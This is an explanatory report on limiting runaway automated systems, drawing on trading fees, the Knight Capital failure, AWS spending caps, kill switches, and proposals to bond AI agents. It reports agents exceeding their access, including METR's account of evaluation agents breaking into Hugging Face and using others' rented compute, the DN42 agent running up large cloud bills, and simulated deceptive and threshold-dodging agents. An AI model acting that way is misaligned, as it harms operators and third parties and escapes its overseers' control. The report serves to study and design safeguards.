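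This response was large for such a small charge. At 50 messages per trade, the message charge added about 1.1 cents to the cost of each trade, less than the 3.3-cent rise in the charge for the trade itself. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty explains much of the response. IIROC divided its costs among users after the month had ended, so nobody knew in April what a message would cost, and each trader's bill depended on how much the others cut back. If everyone sends 30% fewer messages, a regulator that has to recover the same costs must charge 43% more per message. That makes it hard to set such a fee at the level where misuse stops being profitable.

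The study has no comparison market, and April was quieter in other ways, with the value of trading in the average share falling by 24%. However, Malinova and colleagues adjusted for volatility and saw no similar drop in American message traffic. They also cite a study of Chi-X, a smaller Canadian exchange, that found wider spreads over 19 months.

### Who paid for it

Brokers passed the charges on to their most active clients, and electronic traders' share of IIROC's surveillance fees rose from about 80% to more than 95%. Others bore some of the cost indirectly. Malinova and colleagues calculated each group's gains or losses by comparing its trading prices with the day's closing price. Retail traders are members of the public who trade through a broker, and the institutions here are clients that build up or sell very large holdings. A market order trades immediately at the best available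 price, and a limit order waits at a price the trader has chosen.

| Average gain or loss per $10,000 traded | March 2012 | April 2012 | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail traders, market orders | −$3.20 | −$4.30 | no |
| Retail traders, limit orders | −$1.60 | −$5.20 | yes |
| Retail traders, all orders | −$3.90 | −$6.40 | yes |
| Institutions, market orders | +$3.20 | +$7.20 | yes |
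| Institutions, limit orders | −$0.40 | −$1.20 | no |
| Institutions, all orders | +$2.40 | +$3.50 | no |

Retail traders did not pay significantly wider spreads on market orders, but they lost money on limit orders, which make up nearly half of their trading. Institutions paid wider spreads, but prices moved in their favour after they traded. A later version of the study, Malinova and colleagues' *Taxing high frequency market making* (2016), found that retail traders' costs rose along with spreads, according to *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2017).

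Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, studied a Canadian rule change that reduced high-frequency traders' orders. They too found wider spreads, but large institutional orders moved prices against the institutions less than before. They associate high-frequency trading with lower costs for small trades and higher costs for large, well-informed ones.

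A flat charge per message applies equally to genuine offers and to orders meant to mislead other traders. The 94 message-intensive traders supplied the waiting offer in about 48% of all transactions, so much of the charge fell on a service that other people used. ICANN's charge on deleted domain names did less damage because a name that a taster returned had been no use to anyone else, whereas a cancelled order may have been a real offer until its price went out of date.

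### Charging for orders that don't lead to trades

One day after the Canadian change, Italy's stock exchange introduced a charge aimed more narrowly at suspicious behaviour. The Italian regulator, CONSOB, feared that high-speed traders were cancelling orders so quickly that they gave a false impression of supply and demand. The exchange began to charge any member firm that placed more than 100 orders in a day for each trade it made:

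charge = rate × (orders − 100 × trades)

The rate was 1 euro cent per excess order, rising to 2 cents for firms above 500 orders per trade and 2.5 cents above 1,000. No firm had to pay more than €1,000 a day. A firm that placed 200,000 orders and made 1,000 trades would owe €1,000 for its 100,000 excess orders, and could place more orders that day at no extra charge.

In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) matched 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and followed both groups for two months before and after the Italian exchange introduced its charge. Spreads on the Italian shares did not widen relative to the others, but the amount on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the best five price levels. Each trade also moved prices about 45% further, which makes large orders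 more expensive. Turnover fell by about 10%, and this was not just trading moving to rival exchanges without a charge, because combined turnover across all exchanges fell too.

The size of the charge can't explain such a strong response. Before the charge, only seven of perhaps 90 firms averaged more than 100 orders per trade. Afterwards, the market-wide average fell to 10 or less, and the charge raised almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected feared provoking CONSOB into stricter rules more than paying €1,000 a day.

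The damage to the market is less certain than the fall in orders. Capelle-Blancard's *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* (2017) examined the Italian market from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that neither this charge nor a later tax on share purchases had a meaningful impact. The longer period gives traders more time to adjust but also includes more unrelated events. Friederich and Payne's short-term result is more convincing because they used a comparison group.

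Oslo's stock exchange tried to exempt useful orders from its message fee. From September 2012, it charged 0.05 kroner, a little under one US cent, for each message above a monthly ratio of 70 per trade. It didn't count orders that stayed in place for more than a second, or changes that improved the price or increased the quantity. It also excluded trades worth less than 500 kroner, so firms could not improve their ratio with many tiny trades.

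Jørgensen and colleagues found that spreads, volatility and the amount on offer did not get worse, and they credit the exemptions. Another possible reason is that the charge had little effect on the ratio of messages to trades. Across all shares, the ratio averaged 17.3 in early 2012 and 16.7 that autumn, a difference that is not statistically significant. In shares where it had exceeded 70 at least once in 2011, it fell further, from 28.3 to 23.6.

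India has also been widening its exemptions. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) penalises high ratios of orders to trades. Since 6 April 2026, SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) has exempted designated market makers, as well as orders for share options priced within 40% or 20 rupees of the last trade, whichever is greater. The exempt range for shares and futures is still 0.75%, according to Business Today's *New SEBI rule for stock market only applicable to these traders* (2026).

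### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

None of these charges would have stopped the runaway software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The account below comes from a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

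In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so any order meant for the new code would start Power Peg if it reached the eighth server. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

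| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | A Knight system sent staff automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before trading began. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. The eighth server began processing customers' orders and kept sending new orders for each one after it was complete. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account. |
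| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to start Power Peg as well. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders. |

The system had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The trades also changed the prices other investors got. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

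At Canada's prices, 4 million trades would have cost Knight $220,000, and 4 million messages another $880. An order-to-trade charge probably wouldn't have applied, because so many of the orders led to trades. With 4 million trades, Knight would have had to send 400 million orders to reach Italy's threshold.

### The market access rule and the unconnected limit

A rule against this kind of accident, the SEC's market access rule, was already in force. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and the rest by November 2011. Any broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block an order before it is sent if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders of abnormal price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive must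 certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. After 45 minutes, Knight held positions worth $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. If they had all passed through that account at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the system in less than a second.

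The firm relied on staff watching a monitoring program that recorded positions only after the trades had happened. The program didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Most of Knight's automatic checks examined customers' orders before they reached the system that divided them into smaller ones. The 212 orders were legitimate, and the fault multiplied them only afterwards. A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving that system could have revealed the problem. At least one of Knight's trading groups also had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses became too large, so the firm knew how to build such a stop.

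Reviews missed the gap because Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the order system itself failed. In October 2011, another part of the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012, less than five months before the accident.

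Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, less than 3% of what it had already lost in the accident (SEC, 2013). The firm already had a strong financial reason to prevent the loss, so a larger fine might not have changed much. We can't judge from this case how often the rule works, because orders that brokers block in time rarely attract attention.

### India's limit of ten orders a second

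India regulates small investors' trading programs according to how fast they send orders. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires people who write their own programs to register them with an exchange only if the programs exceed a set order rate. Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* gives the threshold as 10 orders a second on each exchange. Brokers must reject orders above that rate unless they come from a registered program.

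Programs below the threshold don't need registration, but brokers still have to label their orders. India's National Stock Exchange counts every order that arrives through a customer's software connection as automated (*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2025), so an AI agent that trades this way is already covered. Each registered program gets its own identifier, which the broker attaches to each of its orders. If the program malfunctions, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to block only that program.

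SEBI had planned to apply the rules from August 2025, but brokers and software vendors asked for more time. SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready begin in October and applied them to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

Ten orders a second is a generous limit. It allows 225,000 orders in a trading day of six and a quarter hours, nearly as many messages as Canada's average message-intensive trader sent. But it would hold a runaway program to 27,000 orders in 45 minutes, compared with Knight's 4 million trades. If each order did as much damage as one of Knight's trades, the loss would be about $3 million instead of $460 million. The limit doesn't restrict the size of orders, however, so a program that sent much larger ones could lose far more.

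SEBI's rules also make it harder to get around the order limit by using other people's accounts. A customer's own program must connect from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved, and only family members may share an address. Zerodha, an Indian broker, says this is meant to stop unregistered money managers from trading for many people through shared passwords.

Brokers must also end every software session daily. FYERS customers will have to log in again each day with two-factor authentication, according to *SEBI's new algo trading rules kick in on April 1*, because the broker is discontinuing the method that kept programs running continuously. A forgotten program should therefore stop within a day.

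Zerodha's customers already had a limit of 10 orders a second, so their new burden comes mainly from the fixed address and the other security rules. Automated programs also may not place market orders, which rules out some simple strategies. The rules have applied to all brokers for only eight months, which is too short to judge whether they have reduced misuse or losses.

Stricter rules apply to programs whose logic the user can't see. Their provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each program, and register the program again whenever its logic changes. Most AI agents would probably fall under these rules. A provider that updated its model every few weeks might have to register the agent again each time, which would be expensive and could discourage updates that fix faults.

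### Applying these measures to AI agents

The accounting agent that made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour failed in much the same way as Knight's system. A stop has to be placed at the last point before an action reaches the outside world, because the original request would pass checks, as it did at Knight. The Canadian results also support Loder and colleagues' warning that a flat fee can block messages that recipients want.

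Financial regulators have a great advantage because orders reach an exchange through a limited number of licensed firms. Italy's exchange had about 90 members, and the few that exceeded its threshold were easy to identify and warn. Indian brokers are responsible for the software that connects through them. AI agents, by contrast, can use thousands of websites, email providers and software services, most of which don't know who operates the agents.

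Trading orders are also easy to measure. An order to buy 100 shares at $20 commits the buyer to at most $2,000, so a broker can check that amount against a limit before sending the order. An email or a legal complaint has no comparable figure. Purchases and rented computing power are closer to trading because they have prices and identifiable customers, which spending caps can use.

Operators may also have different incentives. Knight bore an enormous loss itself, so it had good reason to install a working stop afterwards. An operator whose agent floods a court with complaints bears little of the court's costs, so it may not pay for better controls unless the court or a regulator requires them.

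The trading rules would be easiest to copy where one organisation controls all access to a system and knows who is using it. A patent office, for example, could give each registered agent an identifier, let small users file up to a modest limit without registering, and suspend one faulty agent without blocking the firm that runs it. It would still need a measure of each filing's size, such as Naito's complexity score.

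## Spending caps on agents that run out of control

Controlling access and knowing the customer are not enough to prevent a runaway bill. In May 2026, the agent mentioned earlier that tried to scan a hobby network reportedly ran up $6,531.30 in charges for its operator in about a day, through an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet.

### The agent that tried to join DN42

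DN42 is a private network where hobbyists practise with the technology that connects the internet. On 9 May, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site that holds the network's registry. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the account introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. The agent's instructions prevented it from writing code in the registry, so it asked an administrator to do the work. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

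DN42's members told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. The owner agreed. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) reports that later that day the agent proposed scanning a whole range of addresses every hour. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, then deployed the same template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole set each time.

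The plan couldn't have worked at any price, because the range contains about 10³⁶ addresses. One member estimated that scanning a single small block would take around a thousand years. Members also estimated that a $5-a-month server could have handled a sensible version of the job.

Some members then set out to waste the operator's money by giving the agent pointless calculations and errands. The agent kept urging them to hurry, saying its servers were already running and "consuming credits with each passing hour".

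The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card, and shut the agent down. In a message to DN42, the operator promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key. The network's mailing list then received a request for donations towards the bill, but members refused. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

Logan Kelly, writing for a software vendor, points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own reports. One member suspected a scam from the start, and the request for cryptocurrency donations somewhat supports that suspicion. The exact bill is therefore uncertain, but AWS's documentation confirms the billing delay that would have made such a bill possible.

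### Why the charges did not stop it

The agent even mentioned that its servers were costing money, but the person who had to pay found out too late. AWS updates the billing data behind its budget alerts at least once a day, and the alerts follow the same schedule. The possible loss is therefore

loss = alert threshold + spending per hour × hours until someone acts

The DN42 bill averaged $272 an hour. With a $50 spending alert that arrived 24 hours late, the operator could have lost about $6,580. An alert triggered by the launch of a large server would have arrived within minutes, because AWS logs launches much faster than it calculates their cost. If the operator had acted on it within five minutes, the loss would have been about $23 at the same average rate.

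AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold, so an operator who misses it gets no reminder from that alert. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of past usage, so new customers don't get them at first. AWS also warns that costs may pass the threshold before the notification arrives.

The same delay helps thieves. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models, which cost the agency $14,000 in one day. The agency had experimented with a chatbot that should have cost less than $100, but its keys gave access to every model AWS offered.

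Operators also find it hard to choose a sensible threshold, because they can't predict how many actions a task will take. A failed step may lead to one retry or thousands. Long runs also become more expensive with each step, since an agent usually rereads its earlier work before each new call. If every step adds *a* tokens to that record, the total the agent reads over *n* steps is

*a* × *n* × (*n* + 1) ÷ 2

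If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far at every step, it reads about 10 million tokens over 100 steps and about 40 million over 200, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the tokens read.

The cost multiplies again when an agent starts sub-agents to do parts of its work. If an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those nine starts another three, 40 agents are running. An operator who expected to pay for one may not know about the other 39.

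### Caps that take effect before the money is spent

AWS lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, such as stopping a server. These actions still depend on delayed billing data, and auto scaling can undo them. Many customers use this feature to replace servers that stop, and it will restart a server that a budget action has just shut down unless a second action removes its permission to do so.

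A hard cap has to check each action in advance. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, all enforced by software outside the agent. An agent that has been misled by a malicious message then can't remove its own limit. Since nobody knows the exact cost of a call until it finishes, the software can allow the next call only if

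money spent + maximum cost of calls in progress + maximum cost of the next call ≤ cap

When agents work in parallel, a spending cap needs to count money committed to calls still in progress as well as money already spent. If $1 remains and ten sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, software that counts only money already spent can let each of them start a $1 call, for a total of $10.

Operators must also decide what each cap covers. A cap on the whole account limits the total bill, but a single faulty run can use up the allowance and stop every other agent on the account. A cap on each run prevents that, but the total can still grow with the number of runs. A $5 cap on each agent would let the family of 40 spend $200, unless sub-agents draw on their parent's allowance.

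AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* ranks customers' controls on a five-level scale. Account budgets with basic alerts are at the second level, and enforced limits per cycle, task and day are at the third. The budget checks available for x402 payments put a hard cap on purchases, but they can't include money the agent spends elsewhere.

### Maximum loss with several layers

Suppose a small business uses an agent to collect suppliers' prices. Each paid call costs at most 50 cents, and the agent normally makes no more than one call a minute.

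| Layer | Limit | Maximum cost it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200 calls per run | $100 per run |
| Time | 2 hours per run | $60 per run |
| Repeated calls | Stop after 5 identical calls in a row | $2.50 per loop |
| Money | $20 per run, checked before each call | $20 per run |
| Cloud account | Two small servers at a time, 10 cents an hour each | $4.80 a day |

Calls in a run can cost at most $20 if every layer works. The servers need a separate limit because they keep costing money after the agent stops. If the business discovers the problem a day later, it will have lost at most $24.80.

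The other layers limit the cost when one fails. If the money check breaks, the time limit caps the cost of calls at $60. If the agent also starts making calls much faster than expected, the step limit caps the cost at $100. The check for repeated calls catches a simple loop much earlier, but an agent that changes a word in each call would get past it.

None of these limits would catch a scheduling fault that started a new run every hour. Each run would stay within its $20 limit, but together they could spend $480 a day. A further cap of $60 a day across all runs would limit the total, including servers, to $64.80 a day, or $194.40 over a three-day weekend.

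A limit of 200 calls would have stopped the accounting agent described at the beginning after about $670 instead of $50,000. It would have been less useful on DN42, because a single call can start a server that runs for days. The cloud-account layer would have mattered most there. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account and blocking expensive types of server in it, which would have made the DN42 agent's requests for large servers fail. AWS has offered the necessary controls for years.

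### Whether models keep to a stated budget

An operator might try to avoid all this by telling the agent how much it may spend. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 765 tasks. For each task they gave an agent about 20 tools, priced at random between 5 and 50 units per call, and a budget of 50 units. Some agents were not told the prices, while others saw the prices and a running total of their spending. In a third group of tests, outside software blocked calls that would exceed the budget.

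| | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: tasks solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running total shown | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Outside blocking, five methods | 0% | 44.9–63.8% | 0% | 52.8–76.0% |

The information made a large difference, especially for GPT-5 nano, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the overspending to repeated retries and unproductive exploration. Blocking also raised the number of tasks solved, partly because their scoring gives no credit for an answer that costs too much.

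The most successful method estimates the cost of the agent's plan before allowing a call. A second model simulates the rest of the plan, and the software divides each tool's price by the estimated chance that the call will give the agent what it needs. A 10-unit tool that works half the time counts as 20 units, since the agent would need two attempts on average. If the whole plan looks too expensive, the software blocks the call and shows the agent what the money would have been spent on. This method used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent working without price information, so it makes sense mainly when tools cost much more than computation.

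Both models were small and are now old, and newer ones may keep to budgets better. A running total is also easy to provide. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes an add-on that shows an agent its used and remaining budget for each tool at every step.

Larger models have trouble judging how much more they will need to finish a task. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each model working without a budget. Then they replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model to estimate, as a range, how much more it would need, or to say that the task couldn't be finished within the limit.

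In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that were better at a task were not reliably better at estimating its cost, so an operator can't solve the problem just by choosing the most capable model.

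The warnings were still worth acting on. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that were going to succeed, reducing the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But depending on the model, 42–63% of failed runs never triggered a stop, so a hard cap is still needed alongside the warnings.

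Training improved some of these judgements. Training on examples raised a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish a box-pushing puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training, its estimated ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

### Cheap harm, borrowed money and groups of agents

A spending cap limits harm only when the operator has to spend money to cause it. The fraudulent messages in the first invented example cost $20 a day to produce and did $2,000 of harm, so a $20 cap would not have prevented any of it. A fraudster would also set the cap high enough for the fraud to continue.

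An agent can spend even less when it does damage by accident. Bell (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, gives the example of an agent told to remove one file from a software project's history. If the agent runs the command with the wrong setting, it destroys the project. To the agent, writing a file and destroying a project's history are both tool calls, and they may cost almost the same. Bell adds that the usual benchmarks give the same failing mark to an agent that destroys the project and one that declines the task because it isn't confident.

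Sachin Malhotra's *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026) proposes budgets that also account for how many things an agent changes, how fast, and whether anyone can notice and undo the damage. Malhotra, who works at Anthropic, would limit the rate of every change and require a person to be involved in risky actions whose failures are hard to notice. An agent might be allowed to correct 100 customer records an hour but delete only five. This approach requires someone to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, which is harder than adding up their prices.

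A cap on a user's own account also does not limit what they spend on someone else's. The thieves who used the agency's keys would not have reached even a very low limit on their own accounts. A cap on the agency's account would have protected it, but only if the agency had thought to set one for a service it hardly used.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents with little budget left for their own tasks were persuaded to take risks that helped the group. Agents also gained access to computing capacity that someone else had rented, so limiting each agent's budget would not by itself have limited what the group could use.

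A thousand agents that each stay within a $20 cap can together spend $20,000. If one operator runs all of them, it can prevent this with a shared cap. If they belong to different operators, each operator may comply with its own limit while a court or website receives the combined volume, and only the recipient can then count the total.

### A stop that does not depend on price

An operator can also halt an agent regardless of how much it is spending. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system works equally well on agents whose actions are free, and one order can stop a job even if no single agent in it has reached a spending limit.

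The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order, so any delay in noticing the problem adds to the loss. Another 35 seconds would have cost about $490 at the accounting agent's rate of spending and about $6 million at Knight Capital's rate of loss. Stopping a model's output also doesn't shut down servers the agent has already rented or undo messages it has sent, so the operator still needs limits on renting servers and sending messages.

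Many companies that use agents have had weaker controls. A post on the site of ServiceNow, a workplace-software company, told customers that its planned "AI Kill Switch" was still a month or two away. The post suggested several other ways to stop agents in the meantime, starting with cancelling a running workflow from a menu. That works for one faulty agent if somebody is watching it, but it would take much longer with hundreds.

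### Unfinished work and unpaid bills

If a hard cap stops an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, the company may be worse off than if the agent had never started. AWS therefore recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget, and keeping sudden cut-offs for individual runs that have clearly gone wrong. Slowing lets a busy agent that is working properly finish later, but it also gives a runaway agent more time, so a runaway agent still needs a fixed limit. For tasks that are dangerous to leave unfinished, an operator could set aside part of the budget for undoing the work.

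A tight budget can also make an agent's work worse. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents change their choice of tools when the budget changes, and warns that an agent that always picks the cheapest tool may get the answer wrong when cheap evidence isn't enough. For example, a business could save $2 on research and then lose more than that by ordering from the wrong supplier.

Automatic cut-offs also depend on correct data. No-Code IRL discusses a billing fault at a cloud provider that produced an estimate of $1.7 billion, and warns that a budget action set to remove permissions could take a company's live services offline in response. It doesn't name a company this happened to. A business can reduce the risk by keeping its agents in a separate account, as InfoQ advises, so that a false alarm stops the agents without closing its online shop.

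Outsiders can exploit a cap too. DN42's members deliberately wasted the agent's resources, and with a $50 cap they could have shut it down by making it spend $50. The operator would have lost much less than $6,531, but a competitor could do the same to a business whose customers rely on its agent. Limiting how much each outside user can make the agent spend would help, though the operator would have to be able to tell users apart.

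Without caps, small operators can face bills far larger than their normal spending. The agency ran up $14,000 in one day, more than 75 years of its usual AWS bills. AWS forgave 71% of the DN42 bill, but customers can't count on that, and the remaining $1,894 is still a lot for a hobby project. Magnus Eriksson, a former AWS employee quoted by InfoQ, argued that AWS should make billing data available almost immediately. That would help customers who lack the technical skill that most of the layers described above require.

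The agent also took up the time of DN42's volunteers, who banned it and adopted a rule that only real people could participate. The new rule would also exclude another agent that had followed the registration guide and submitted a correct request about two months earlier.

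## Proposals to tax and bond AI agents, and simulations of them

DN42 banned agents, but several researchers have proposed systems that would let them take part while keeping someone answerable for them. Most of the evidence for these proposals comes from arguments, mathematical models and simulations.

### Identity and payments as points of control

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agent, which they compare to traffic lights and speed cameras rather than driver training. One is identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when something goes wrong, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Fraud gives platforms a reason to require identity binding. For example, one person defrauded Spotify of millions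 of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

Chan and colleagues would also give each running copy of an agent an ID that links it to any sub-agents it starts. A website could then count 40 linked agents against one quota. Their third idea is for websites to open a separate entrance for agents and attract them to it with looser rate limits than the human entrance has. In an emergency, a website could close the agents' entrance without locking people out. But some agents can already pass for people, and they could keep using the human entrance.

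In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan argues that private companies will build most of these systems because customers want agents they can control. In Chan's view, the only thing governments clearly need to do is let companies check official IDs. Beyond that, they should watch for problems such as default spending limits that are too high, or platforms that give favoured agents higher rate limits. Chan sees a stronger case for government action against failures that hit many companies at once, since customers rarely choose a product for its effect on the whole system.

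The argument from incentives works well for spending caps, which protect the customer who pays for the agent, but less well for limits on what an agent sends to other people.

Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests using payment systems instead, by registering the wallets that agents control, capping the number and value of their payments, and preparing to cut off their access in an emergency. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments division, but the post appeared on a staff blog and doesn't represent the Bank's position. A few large networks handle most payments, and they already have to check customers and block illegal transfers. Agents could avoid these networks by using cryptocurrency, but most would eventually need to exchange it for ordinary money, and regulators could intervene at that point.

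Like other spending caps, caps on payments would do little to prevent fraud that is cheap to commit. Closing the account that receives the victims' money would hurt a fraudster much more. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, adds that access to payments is riskier when an agent can also earn money and buy computing power, so regulators should decide on all three kinds of access together.

### Separate markets and forfeitable tokens

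In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider giving agents a partly sealed market with its own currency. Agents or their owners could exchange this currency for a budget of computing power or real-world actions, possibly under human oversight. Limiting these exchanges would cap what the agents could collectively do outside the market. The main purpose is to keep a sudden crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. But people with more capable agents already tend to get better deals in negotiations, and selling action budgets for money could further advantage the rich.

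*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers, which would raise transaction costs or limit rates in stages. It addresses groups of agents that can together do things that none could do alone. A rule for the whole market might limit such a group even though a cap on each agent doesn't.

*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes that AI agents put up their reputation as a deposit. Each agent would have identity tokens that it couldn't sell, and would lock them up to gain access to risky work. A trading agent, for example, might lock up a token certifying good conduct to receive live stock prices. If it manipulated the market, it would lose part of its deposit, and repeated offences would put it on a temporary blacklist. Panels that include people would decide disputed cases.

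Because nobody can sell the tokens, losing them penalizes an agent only if it needs the access they provide and can't easily get new ones. Chaffer would cap how many tokens each agent can stake for voting power, to limit the influence of wealthy owners. But the proposal lets agents lease their tokens to others, which brings back the problem of lent credentials. Chaffer describes the scheme as purely theoretical.

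### The SWARM simulation

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested taxes, audits and freezes on simulated agents. In their program, SWARM, one agent proposes an interaction to another. The program can't observe directly whether an interaction does good or harm, so it estimates the probability of a good outcome, *p*, from signs such as progress on the task and the amount of work that had to be redone. The agent that proposed the interaction receives

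payoff = half the expected surplus − payment to the other agent − cost of the rules − ρ × expected harm + value of reputation

where

expected surplus = *p* × gain from a good outcome − (1 − *p*) × loss from a bad one

expected harm = (1 − *p*) × harm to others from a bad outcome

In the baseline, a good outcome gains 2, while a bad one loses 1 and does 2 of harm to others. If *p* is 0.7, the expected surplus is 1.1, or 0.55 for each agent, and the expected harm is 0.6. Each agent has to pay for a share ρ of the harm. At ρ = 0 the agents pay nothing, and at ρ = 1 each pays 0.6 and ends up 0.05 worse off, before the other terms.

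SWARM can tax every interaction, penalise violations found in random audits, and freeze agents whose average harmfulness passes a threshold. It can also require a deposit and confiscate part of it after a violation, but the experiments that change one rule at a time never vary the deposit.

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios five times each, with different random seeds. Every run had 20 rounds of 15 steps.

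| Scenario | Agents | Tax | Freeze threshold | Chance of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 0% | none | none |
| Strict rules | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 10% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Adaptive rules | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | 15% |
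| Misalignment | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 5% | 0.70 | 10% |
| Threshold dancers | 2 honest, 3 cautious, 3 threshold dancers | 5% | 0.80 | 10% |
| Collusion | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 5% | 0.60 | none |

Opportunistic agents pursue quick payoffs, deceptive ones fake the signs of good work, and adversarial ones try to do as much harm as possible. Threshold dancers do as they like but stay just within the limit that would trigger a freeze.

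Total welfare was 40.2% lower under strict rules (108.50) than in the baseline (181.38). Toxicity, the average probability that an accepted interaction is harmful, was 0.300 in both. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that strict rules greatly reduce welfare without improving safety. But the strict scenario also had an adversarial agent and a second opportunist that the baseline lacked, and the gains, losses and harms in it were larger. The rules may have kept toxicity from rising in a worse population, but this comparison can't establish that.

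In the red-team scenario, the safety rules eventually shut the market down, and the later rounds had no interactions. Threshold dancers produced the highest welfare, 354.80, but also a toxicity of 0.353. Fraudsters use a similar tactic when they keep each account just under a rate limit.

### Changing one rule at a time

The experiments that vary a single rule are more informative, because the agents stay the same.

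| Rule | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72.4 |
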